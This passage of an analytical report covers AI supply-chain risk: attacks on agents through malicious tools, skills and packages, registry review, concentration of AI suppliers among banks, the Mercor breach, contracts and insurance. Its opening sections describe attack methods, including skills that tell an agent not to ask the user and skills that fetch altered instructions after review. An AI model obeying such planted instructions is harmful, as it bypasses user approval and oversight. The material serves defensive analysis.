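The developer of an ordinary program chooses its libraries before release, when someone can review them, but an agent can choose a component in the middle of a task. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a business trip to Berlin. The agent searches for hotels, reads a blog post that promises a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a software library that the post recommends. The company could not have reviewed that library when it approved the agent.

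Yang and colleagues divide an agent's use of a tool into finding it, loading its code and running it. An attacker can interfere at any stage. For example, they can write a malicious tool's description to closely match common requests, so that the agent chooses that tool over the genuine one. AI models sometimes invent names for software packages, and tend to repeat them, so an attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent to install the package. Even a genuine tool can do harm if the agent runs it with more access than the task requires.

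Approval therefore has to happen when the agent is about to load something new. Software outside the agent should enforce it, because a skill can include instructions not to ask. Liu and colleagues found a skill that banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Asking a person to approve every action would probably fail too, since people get used to warnings and stop reading them. It makes more sense to ask only about unfamiliar components and actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds.

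An agent's permissions have to fit its task. When a customer asks where their sofa is, the shop's agent needs read access to one order for a few minutes. Neither the agent nor any tool it adds during the task needs a permanent password to the whole database.

Logs should record which component the agent chose, its exact version, where it came from and what it did. The agent's own account isn't enough. With postmark-mcp, that account would have shown successful emails, and the extra recipient would have appeared only in the email service's records. Old logs matter too, because an attack may begin long after the attacker plants it (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026).

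### How well registry review works

Registries can remove malicious skills quickly once someone reports them, but are less reliable at spotting them. One TrojanPony skill was still on the registry skills.sh in late November, marked as having passed three independent security audits.

Combining methods helps less than one might hope. Pandey and colleagues had one AI model read each skill's files and another judge what happened when an agent ran it. The first model flagged 303 skills as threats and the second flagged 44, but only 11 were on both lists. Each method can detect things that the other can't, and some of the skills flagged by only one are probably false alarms. More reassuringly, reviewers who read 140 apparently harmless skills in full found no missed threats.

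A skill's behaviour can also change after it passes review. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration from June in which a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill passed every check, the firm changed the content at that address. A scanner that examined only the skill's files couldn't have caught this, because the files never changed.

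A skill's popularity is not a substitute for reviewing it. Pandey and colleagues found no trend in the threat rate on skillsmp between skills with more stars and those with fewer. On ClawHub, the rate was 4.6% in the least downloaded group and still 2.0% in the most downloaded.

### Narrow permissions

Skill authors can list the tools their skill uses, but in at least one major agent, the list doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. It only lets the agent use them without asking the user. Pandey and colleagues could read the settings of 6,061 skills. Only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do.

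Users therefore have to set limits in the agent or the computer it runs on. Such limits are widely needed, since half the skills in the study could run system commands and 13% could reach credentials. A useful place to start is the 397 skills, about 6% of the sample, that could both reach credentials and send data over the network. Most are probably harmless, but a thief needs both abilities, and there are few enough of these skills for people to read.

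Narrow permissions would have stopped the weather skill from stealing credentials if the agent had kept those credentials out of the skill's reach. Such permissions would have helped less with postmark-mcp, because an email connector has to be able to send email. The shop would have needed its email provider to enforce a more specific rule that order updates may go only to the address on the order.

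### Company-approved lists

A company can also let its agents use only components that its staff have checked. Evidence on how well this works is thin. In 98 sources, Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 proposals to use a particular safeguard against a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of these, and few of those tested gave strong protection. The argument for allowing only checked components is based mainly on how this rule would have fared against known attacks.

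A list of approved add-ons would have blocked the ClawHavoc skills unless a reviewer had approved one, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a skill that requires an unknown program. A list that named only the postmark-mcp package would have allowed the malicious version 1.0.16, but one that named an exact earlier version would have kept the company on the harmless code. A reviewer who checked the publisher might have rejected the package, because Postmark's real connector came from a different publisher.

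Exact versions are harder to enforce for the software that skills depend on. Of the 2,871 skills with dependencies in Pandey and colleagues' study, 99% had at least one dependency without a fixed version. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of an approved skill and all its dependencies, and by rejecting skills that fetch instructions from the web.

The main drawback of requiring approval is inconvenience. The furniture shop's assistant might need five add-ons, which one person could review in a day or two. A programmer's agent may need a new one every hour, and Koi warns that developers already adopt AI tools without telling their security teams. A slow approval process would encourage more of that. One compromise is to let the agent try unlisted components on an isolated machine with no credentials or customer data, and require approval only before those components move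 to a system that has either.

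## One AI supplier, many banks: estimating likelihood and reach

A company that approves every component its agents use can't examine each one in depth, so it has to decide which to examine most closely. To do that, it needs to estimate how likely an attacker is to compromise a component and how many organisations the compromise would harm. Banks have more reason than the furniture shop to make both estimates, because they owe one another money and increasingly buy AI from the same few suppliers.

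### Past incidents, expert judgement and flaw scores

The simplest way to estimate likelihood is to count past incidents. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 cases reported to the public AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Seven (5%) involved the supply chain, which is about 15 a year. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 31 a year.

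Unreported incidents are a bigger problem. Huwyler suspects that the database contains few cases of biased or deteriorating models because companies keep such failures to themselves. It probably also contains few supply chain compromises that victims fixed quietly or never noticed. The count also can't be converted into a rate without the number of organisations at risk, since 15 incidents a year would be a high rate among 1,000 organisations and a tiny one among a million.

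A firm's own history is even less informative. A firm that has gone ten years without a compromise can't confidently rule out a 25% yearly chance of one, because about one in 18 firms facing that chance would have the same record by luck.

Experts can consider events that haven't happened yet, such as an attack on a supplier the firm has just hired. But they are partly guessing, and many firms record their guesses only as "low", "medium" or "high" on a chart. Huwyler cites research showing that such charts give arbitrary and inconsistent results.

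Known software flaws are scored more systematically. The public CVE catalogue gives each reported flaw an identifier. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. These scores help a firm decide what to fix first, but they don't cover undiscovered tampering. The malicious LiteLLM releases had no score when people installed them, and a poisoned model may contain no software flaw.

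All of these estimates also go out of date when attackers adapt to defences, as earthquakes don't. An attacker who finds one route closed can look for another, and LiteLLM's October attacker used one that the March hardening hadn't covered. Attackers' tools are improving too. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that AI models are increasingly able to find and exploit software flaws at scale. A rate based on incidents from 2024 is therefore probably too low for 2026.

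### From a threat to a reserve

Huwyler's paper gives a procedure for converting a threat into a sum of money to hold in reserve. It says the procedure has six steps but lists five. The paper has no worked example, so this section uses invented figures for a bank that buys fraud screening from an AI vendor.

1. **Vulnerability assessment.** The bank studies how the vendor's system connects to its own and finds that the vendor screens 60% of its card payments.
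2. **Threat identification.** It chooses the relevant categories from Huwyler's nine, in this case "Supply Chain".
3. **Scenario definition.** It describes a specific event, in which an attacker alters a model update so that the vendor approves certain fraudulent payments.
4. **Parameter calibration.** Using experts and past data, it puts the chance at 10% a year and the loss anywhere between $1 million and $9 million, with every amount equally likely. Any controls would reduce the chance or the loss.
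5. **Reserve setting and reporting.** It calculates how much to set aside and documents the result.

For the last step, the bank can use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates thousands of years and randomly generates whether the event happens in each one and how much it costs. Out of 10,000 simulated years, about 1,000 would include the event and about 500 would have losses above $5 million. The average loss would be $500,000 a year. Huwyler suggests basing the reserve on a measure such as the 95% value at risk, the amount that losses exceed in only 5% of years. Here that amount is $5 million.

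The simulation adds no information about how likely an attack is. If one expert put the yearly chance at 4% and another at 20%, the 95% reserve would be zero using the first estimate and $7 million using the second. The first figure is zero because 96% of the simulated years have no loss, even though a $9 million loss is possible. A bank that relies only on a 95% reserve sets aside nothing for any single event with a yearly chance below 5%, which probably includes most of the disasters it should worry about.

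The categories also overlap. Huwyler puts "poisoned ML libraries" under Poisoning, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM could belong there or under Supply Chain. A bank that adds up its risks by category could count that attack twice. Researchers who count incidents could instead undercount supply chain cases.

### Independent and shared risks

The procedure covers one organisation at a time, which hides the danger of a shared supplier. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance a year of a compromise that would cost it $10 million. In one case, each bank has its own supplier and the risks are independent. In the other, all 100 share one supplier, and a compromise there hits every bank.

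The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases. With separate suppliers, it is 100 × 1% × $10 million. With a shared supplier, it is 1% × $1 billion.

| | 100 separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance that at least one bank is hit | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are hit together | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |
| 95% value at risk for the whole group | $30 million | $0 |

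The chance that every bank fails in the same year is negligible if they use separate suppliers, but 1% if they share one, because their losses are then perfectly correlated. Such correlation can lead insurers to refuse cover.

The 95% value at risk, a standard measure shown in the last row of the table, would mislead a supervisor into concluding that the shared supplier was safer. Experience would usually support that conclusion, because the shared supplier has a 90% chance of going ten years without a compromise. No bank could see the problem in its own figures, since its yearly chance of a compromise is 1% in both versions, so someone has to look at all the banks together.

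### A simulated compromise of the banking system

The example of 100 banks leaves out how damaged banks can harm one another. Leytes (2026) built a computer model of this in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud and financial crime software to banks.

The model has four layers: 60 AI vendors, 220 banks, 1,400 financial exposures between banks, and the banks' customers. The average bank uses about 11 vendors. Half the vendors serve 32 banks or fewer, but the largest serves 194. The simulation starts with one compromised vendor and runs for about a month, in daily steps.

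First, the compromise spreads between vendors. A vendor is at risk if it shares at least one bank with a compromised vendor. Its chance of being compromised that day is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

where m is the number of compromised vendors with which it shares a bank, and α is 10%. With five such vendors, the chance is 41%. Each compromised vendor has an 18% chance per day of recovering, after which it is immune.

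Next, compromised vendors impair the banks they serve. Each bank has an impairment level from 0 (normal) to 1. On each day, the chance that a particular compromised vendor raises it is

h = β × (s ÷ A) × (0.5 + d)

where s is the bank's exposure to the vendor, A is the bank's assets, d is its dependence on AI from 0 to 1, and β is 6. For a bank with average dependence (0.46) and an exposure equal to 5% of its assets, h is about 29%. Each rise adds between 0.10 and 0.35.

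A bank whose impairment reaches 0.40 begins to pass losses to other banks. It usually takes two or three rises to get there. Bank j fails when

Σ wᵢⱼ × η × xᵢ > (1 − φ) × κⱼ × Aⱼ

On the left, w is the exposure between bank i and bank j, η is the share of it that turns into a loss (55%), and x is bank i's impairment, or 1 if it has failed. The sum covers every bank that is passing on losses. On the right, κ is bank j's capital as a share of its assets, and φ is a 6% reduction to allow for fire sales, in which banks under pressure sell assets cheaply. A bank with $100 billion in assets and 13.5% capital would fail once these losses exceeded about $12.7 billion. A single failed bank could cause this if the exposure between the two were above $23 billion.

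| Simulated compromise | Banks impaired at peak | Average loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical vendors | 128 | $1.6 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| The same, with patches taking twice as long | 152 | $2.3 trillion | $4.8 trillion |
| Two of the most critical vendors | 187 | $3.0 trillion | $5.9 trillion |
| One mid-ranking vendor | 71 | $194 billion | $612 billion |
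| One minor vendor | 12 | $0 | $0 |

In the first scenario, about eight banks fail, and the average loss equals roughly a quarter of all the simulated banks' capital. The most critical vendors score about three times as high for criticality as mid-ranking ones but cause more than eight times the loss, partly because they serve more of the largest banks. Compromising ten minor vendors at once impairs only about 27 banks and causes almost no loss.

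Leytes simulated all the data, drawing the vendors, banks, exposures and incidents from statistical distributions chosen to resemble published patterns, and warns that no figure is a forecast for a real institution. The figures for the worst 5% of runs are also fragile because each scenario ran only 20 times.

The weakest assumption is that a compromise can spread between two vendors just because they share a customer. As Leytes acknowledges, real attackers need something like shared code or a shared login system. The assumption greatly affects the results, because the average vendor shares a bank with 41 others. The first compromised vendor would therefore be expected to compromise 0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18, or about 23, others. At the peak of the first scenario, 43 of the 60 vendors are compromised, so the $1.6 trillion is the cost of losing most of the AI industry. The failure of a single supplier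 would probably cost far less. The outbreak would die out at the start only if α were below about 0.4%, and nobody has measured its real value.

Leytes also trained a program to predict which vendors would cause a cascade. Given one vendor that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with about 80% for the best standard method. Leytes concedes this result is biased upwards, because the answers the program learned from came from the same simulator.

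The model is more useful for comparing responses than for predicting losses. Faster patching reduces the damage in the simulation, and this would probably hold under many other assumptions. The model doesn't estimate how likely the first compromise is. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected annual loss in the first scenario is $16 billion, and if it is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1.6 billion.

### What financial authorities know and do

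Regulators have little real data of the kind Leytes had to invent. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) says they are still at an "early stage" in monitoring AI, and that limited data makes dependence on suppliers one of the hardest things to track. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, published advice on this monitoring. Its report, *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector*, includes a case study of the AI supply chain that considers how critical a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily customers could switch. The report also notes that competition in hardware has increased, but that global technology companies control more parts of the supply chain.

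Britain has some of the best figures on financial firms' use of outside AI suppliers. A 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of cloud relationships, 44% of model relationships and 33% of data relationships. The 2026 figure for cloud and computing power was 79%, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on a *Financial Times* report. Only about 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, and the categories may not match exactly, so the rise from 73% to 79% is weak evidence of growing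 concentration.

The supply of models may be concentrated too. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. Many clearly used more than one supplier, which might give them a fallback, but the figures don't show whether they could switch quickly.

The European Union supervises some suppliers directly under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on the resilience of financial firms' technology. In November 2025 it designated 19 technology companies as critical. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Critical suppliers have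 suppliers of their own, and the London Stock Exchange Group also appeared in the data stolen in the hacking campaign that reached LiteLLM. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' power over the cloud companies could still be limited.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. Oversight of the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total, now nine, to stay small.

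The companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK finance, and that banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers. Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

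Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine, although Google is included through its cloud business. Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic looks like a gap, given how many firms use their models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee counts the leading AI developers among the shared dependencies that could threaten the financial system, according to UK Finance, the banking trade body. The committee also points out that a supplier might shut down a shared service as a precaution. A suspected compromise could therefore cause an outage even at banks that never received anything malicious.

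The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that advances in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through shared technologies and providers. Banks expect dependence on critical suppliers to become a greater concern. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents rated it a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

### Bills of materials for AI

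Estimating how far a compromise would reach requires knowing who uses the component. A bill of materials lists everything in a product. For ordinary software, this means the libraries and their versions. An AI bill of materials also covers models, datasets and outside services. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, that one compromise can affect organisations that otherwise have no connection. For example, three banks might buy fraud screening from three different vendors that all run the same model on the same cloud service. Each bank's list of direct suppliers would show a different vendor, so the shared dependency would appear only if the vendors disclosed their own suppliers and someone compared the vendors' lists. The review includes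 AI bills of materials among its priorities for defence.

There seem to be no good figures on how complete these inventories are, but indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In the UK survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, against 77% for those they built. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank that doesn't understand a vendor's system is unlikely to have a full list of its components.

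Missing entries make a supplier's reach look smaller than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 banks depend on a model, but each has only a 50% chance of listing it. A supervisor would find about 30 of them. The supervisor would also miss most of the connections between banks, because any two that share the model have only a 25% chance of both listing it.

Like a list of approved add-ons, an inventory needs exact versions, and frequent updates if agents can add components themselves. Attackers could also use a combined inventory of the whole banking system to choose which supplier to target. Leytes considers disclosure the hardest part of using the banking model in practice, since supervisors need detailed reports from each bank and suppliers need common names for their services. Work on such disclosures has begun under DORA.

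### Does a large supplier make banks safer?

A large supplier can afford a bigger security team than 100 small ones, and it may see attacks on one customer in time to protect the others. But it is also a more valuable target, and its failure affects more people. In July, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said critical suppliers support innovation and growth, but warned that one failure "can reverberate across the financial system".

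The answer depends partly on how much better the large supplier's defences are. Suppose 100 banks each use a different small supplier with a 3% chance of compromise a year, while the large supplier has a 1% chance. Switching to the large supplier would make each bank safer. If a compromise costs each affected bank $10 million, the group's expected loss would fall from $30 million a year to $10 million.

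However, 100 failures at once may cost much more than 100 separate ones. When one bank's payments stop, customers can often use another bank, but they can't if every bank has the same problem. Oakes, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said an outage could also stop firms from settling payments or posting collateral, and lead worried customers to withdraw money. In this example, the large supplier remains the better choice for the group until a simultaneous failure costs more than $3 billion, three times the cost of 100 separate failures. Nobody knows the real multiple, and Leytes's simulation can't provide it because it involves no real losses.

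A bank has little reason to include that extra cost in its own decision, because other banks and their customers would bear much of it. This is the best argument for regulators to supervise large suppliers, but it doesn't justify breaking them up, since small suppliers may be less secure and may all rely on the same cloud company.

Using two suppliers is a common compromise. Form3, for instance, runs its payment services on several cloud providers at once. If each of two suppliers has a 1% chance of an outage on a given day and their risks are independent, the chance that both have one that day is 0.01%. But if both hold the bank's customer data and each has a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year is almost 2%. A second supplier therefore protects a bank against outages but can make data theft more likely, unless the bank withholds its data from the standby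 supplier until the standby is needed.

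## Mercor: who pays when a supplier is breached

Mercor, a San Francisco startup, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to write and grade the material that AI companies use to train their models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it can hold secrets from competing companies as well as its specialists' personal details. In March 2026 attackers got into its systems through the altered LiteLLM packages.

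Contractors have since sued Mercor, and some have also sued the company behind LiteLLM. Mercor could in turn try to recover losses from its suppliers and insurers. How much anyone recovers depends on contracts, insurance and law, the three means of transferring a risk.

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

On 30 March the extortion group Lapsus$ offered Mercor's data for sale on Telegram, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026). Mercor confirmed the next day that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. A spokesperson declined to say whether the incident was connected to Lapsus$ or whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data.

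A different group, TeamPCP, had altered LiteLLM. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data, but that researchers at Wiz thought the two groups had begun working together. TeamPCP had announced plans to join with extortion gangs.

Mercor (2026) gave a fuller account on 25 June, once outside investigators had finished their work.

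| Subject | Mercor's account | What others claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | No figure | About four terabytes (Lapsus$) |
| Contractors | Sensitive information affected for "a very limited subset" of nearly five million | More than 40,000 people (one lawsuit) |
| Customers | Very limited impact | Datasets and details of secret AI projects (unconfirmed reports) |
| Employees | No data affected | Employee data included in the sale (Lapsus$) |

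Several lawsuits repeat the four-terabyte figure, but it originated with the hackers. Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, breaks it down on its page *Mercor Data Breach* into about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records. The firm's complaint takes those numbers from public reporting based on the hackers' claims. Lapsus$ published samples, including what looked like internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some real data, but they don't confirm how much.

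The two figures for contractors may not conflict. Forty thousand is 0.8% of five million, which a company could fairly call a very limited subset. Mercor's assurance about employees doesn't cover the specialists, because they are contractors and Mercor counts them separately.

### Meta paused and OpenAI kept working

Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects while it looked into whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired. Meta avoided the risk, at least for a time, while OpenAI kept the risk as it assessed it.

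Both had to worry about training secrets as well as personal data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explains that Mercor's files could reveal how a lab selects data, how it tells people to label it and what it is trying to teach its models. A rival with enough money can build a similar dataset, but the method behind it is harder to work out from outside.

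Accounts of what Meta did next disagree. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review. In July, Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, drawing on Bloomberg, still described an indefinite suspension. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Foody, Mercor's chief executive, claimed that same month that all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla were customers, which would include Meta. Foody also said that every frontier lab had expanded its work with Mercor since the breach. Unless Meta had resumed work with Mercor without announcing it, at least one of these claims must have been loosely worded.

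Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months to June. Contractors receive 60–70% of what it bills, so Mercor keeps roughly $600–800 million of the $2 billion before its other costs. The growth is good evidence that most customers stayed, but it doesn't show how much the breach cost Mercor, because nobody knows how much the company would have earned with Meta's full business.

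The customers may have responded differently because they had different alternatives. Lazarus raises the possibility that the labs had no other supplier for work on this scale. Meta did have Scale AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, in which it had invested heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to hesitate before sending their training secrets to Scale AI, because Meta, their rival, partly owned it.

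### The contractors' lawsuits

Plaintiffs filed the first lawsuits on 1 April, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. HR Dive, a trade publication, counted at least four that month in the federal court for Northern California. The claims included negligence, breach of an implied contract and unfair competition. By 23 April there were at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

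Lisa Gill's complaint, which has the most detail about security, accuses Mercor of failing to use multi-factor authentication, encrypt sensitive data, restrict access to it, watch for unusual activity or change passwords regularly. Other contractors object to what Mercor collected. In the suit Hausfeld filed on 21 April, they allege that the stolen material included screenshots from monitoring software on their own computers.

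According to ComplianceHub, a site for compliance professionals, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor in Texas along with two companies further upstream, LiteLLM's maker and Delve, a startup that helped companies obtain security certifications. They allege that Delve produced at least 494 fake compliance reports from identical templates, with the auditor's conclusions written before the customer had supplied any evidence. LiteLLM had obtained two certifications through Delve and displayed them to users. After the attack, it dropped Delve and said it would get recertified through a competitor, Vanta.

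The plaintiffs treat that switch as an implicit admission that the certificates were inadequate. This is one of their weaker arguments, because US courts generally don't accept improvements made after an incident as proof of earlier negligence. Mercor wasn't Delve's customer, so to win against Delve the contractors probably have to show that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates and that an honest audit would have prevented the theft. A careful auditor might have objected to the way LiteLLM's pipeline exposed its publishing token, but many would have missed it.

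The case against LiteLLM's maker is more direct, since the pipeline was its own. But the contractors never dealt with LiteLLM, so a court would have to decide whether a software publisher owes a duty to strangers whose data sits on its users' machines.

No court had found any defendant liable when ComplianceHub reviewed the first five cases in April. Teiss reported after the June statement that Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative. Mercor is also contesting where contractors can bring such claims. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June Mercor asked a federal judge in Texas to send a separate case, about whether it misclassifies its workers, to private arbitration.

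The same argument could decide the breach cases. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025) reported that in January 2025 a judge in the Northern California court sent claims over a leak of 75,000 Tesla workers' data to arbitration because of wording in the workers' contracts. Arbitration usually makes each person claim alone, and few people will do that for a small sum. Lawyers have partly overcome this by filing thousands of individual claims at once, since the company often has to pay most of the fees for each. ClaimsHero is already recruiting Mercor contractors. LiteLLM's maker and Delve didn't sign the contractors' agreements, so they may find it harder to use the arbitration clause.

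The contractors could receive little even if they win. ComplianceHub cites a Cornerstone Research survey in which data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 typically came to $1 to $5 per class member. At that rate, a settlement for 40,000 people would total $40,000 to $200,000. The exposure of Social Security numbers and face recordings could raise the total, as could a larger class.

### Contracts: broad promises on copyright, narrow ones on security

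An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a particular kind of claim. A liability cap limits the total that one party can owe the other. The standard business terms that three large AI suppliers used in 2025 offered only limited indemnities. AI companies advertise their indemnities prominently, so a buyer could easily assume that the supplier will pay if something goes wrong with the model.

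| Supplier | Indemnity | Usual cap on other claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic | Claims that paid use of the service or its output infringes intellectual property | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims, including copyright claims over output from its Copilot products | Fees from the previous 12 months, for subscriptions |

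Google has offered a similar indemnity for both training data and output. These indemnities deal mainly with copyright, the risk that worried corporate buyers most when the suppliers introduced them in 2023. None would cover losses from an attacker poisoning a model or stealing a customer's files. To recover those losses, the customer would have to show that the supplier had broken some other promise, such as one to maintain reasonable security, and the liability cap would normally apply. Microsoft's standard agreement removes the cap for breaches of confidentiality, except those involving customer data, which is what a thief is most likely to take.

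A cap based on fees has little to do with the harm a compromise can cause. If the furniture shop pays $6,000 a year for its assistant and a break-in at the vendor exposes 50,000 home addresses, the shop can recover about 12 cents per address. Large customers often negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches, sometimes several times the annual fee, but a small shop has to take the standard terms.

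Users of free software may have no one to claim against if it is compromised. LiteLLM's open-source code comes under the MIT licence, which provides it "as is" and disclaims all liability. This is normal and mostly reasonable, because few people would publish free code if every user could sue them. But an organisation running the free version has accepted the risk of a compromise, even if no one there decided to.

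Liability caps can fail, especially when the supplier has been grossly negligent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta go ahead with claims including gross negligence. The update was flawed rather than compromised, but a victim of tampering could also claim gross negligence. Such a claim would need evidence like LiteLLM's failure to revoke a key it had already listed for revocation.

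Even a generous indemnity is worth only what the supplier can pay. If a small software company promised $500,000 to each of 1,000 customers and one attack reached them all, the company would owe $500 million. It would probably go bankrupt, and its customers would get a fraction of that amount.

### Insurance: whose breach it is, and how many others share it

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, lawyers, letters to the people affected, system repairs and income lost while systems are down. It also covers the cost of defending and settling lawsuits. A company in Mercor's position would claim on this ordinary cover first, because it installed the malicious software itself and the thieves took data from its own systems.

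Its customers would be in a different position, since the break-in happened at a supplier. Many policies cover income lost when a supplier's systems fail, under the name "dependent" or "contingent" business interruption. This cover tends to come with extra conditions:

- The limit is often lower than for a failure of the firm's own systems.
- Payment may start only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours.
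- Some policies cover only suppliers that the firm has named or has a direct contract with, so a failure two steps upstream may not count.

A customer that chooses to stop using a supplier, as Meta did, may also struggle to show that anything interrupted its business. Policies commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, the loss the AI labs feared most.

Insurers have meanwhile begun to exclude AI from other kinds of policy. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the US insurance industry, issued three exclusions for January 2026 that insurers can add to general liability policies. These policies cover businesses when someone else suffers an injury, property damage or harms such as defamation. One exclusion removes cover for all of these harms when they arise from generative AI. Another removes it only for defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to policies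 for products and completed work.

These exclusions probably matter less for a breach like Mercor's than the headlines about them suggested. General liability policies had often excluded data breaches for years, which is why firms buy cyber insurance separately. The theft also had little to do with generative AI, since ordinary malware copied the passwords. The exclusions matter more when an attacker tampers with a model. If someone altered the model behind a repair company's assistant and it gave dangerous advice about a gas boiler, an injured customer's claim would arise from generative AI, and an insurer that had added the exclusion could refuse to pay. The company's cyber insurer might also refuse, because many cyber policies exclude physical injury, and the company would then have no cover for the claim despite holding both policies.

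New policies written for AI fill part of the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian startup Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors, for example when a chatbot becomes much less accurate than it was when the policy began. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with a security standard and audits. Most of this cover developed around models that make mistakes, so a buyer worried about tampering should check whether the policy treats a poisoned model as an error or as a cyberattack, which an insurer could exclude.

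Insurers worry most about correlated losses, because premiums from unaffected clients can't pay for an attack that affects nearly everyone, and some now explicitly limit cover for them. Chubb, one of the largest insurers, introduced wording in 2021 that lets it set separate limits for "widespread" events, including attacks through a software supply chain. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a country. As a result, cover is most limited for attacks like the one on LiteLLM. Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it.

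### What the EU's new product liability law changes

Law can move a loss to a party that never agreed to bear it. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they weren't negligent. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Under the old rules, it was often unclear whether software counted as a product.

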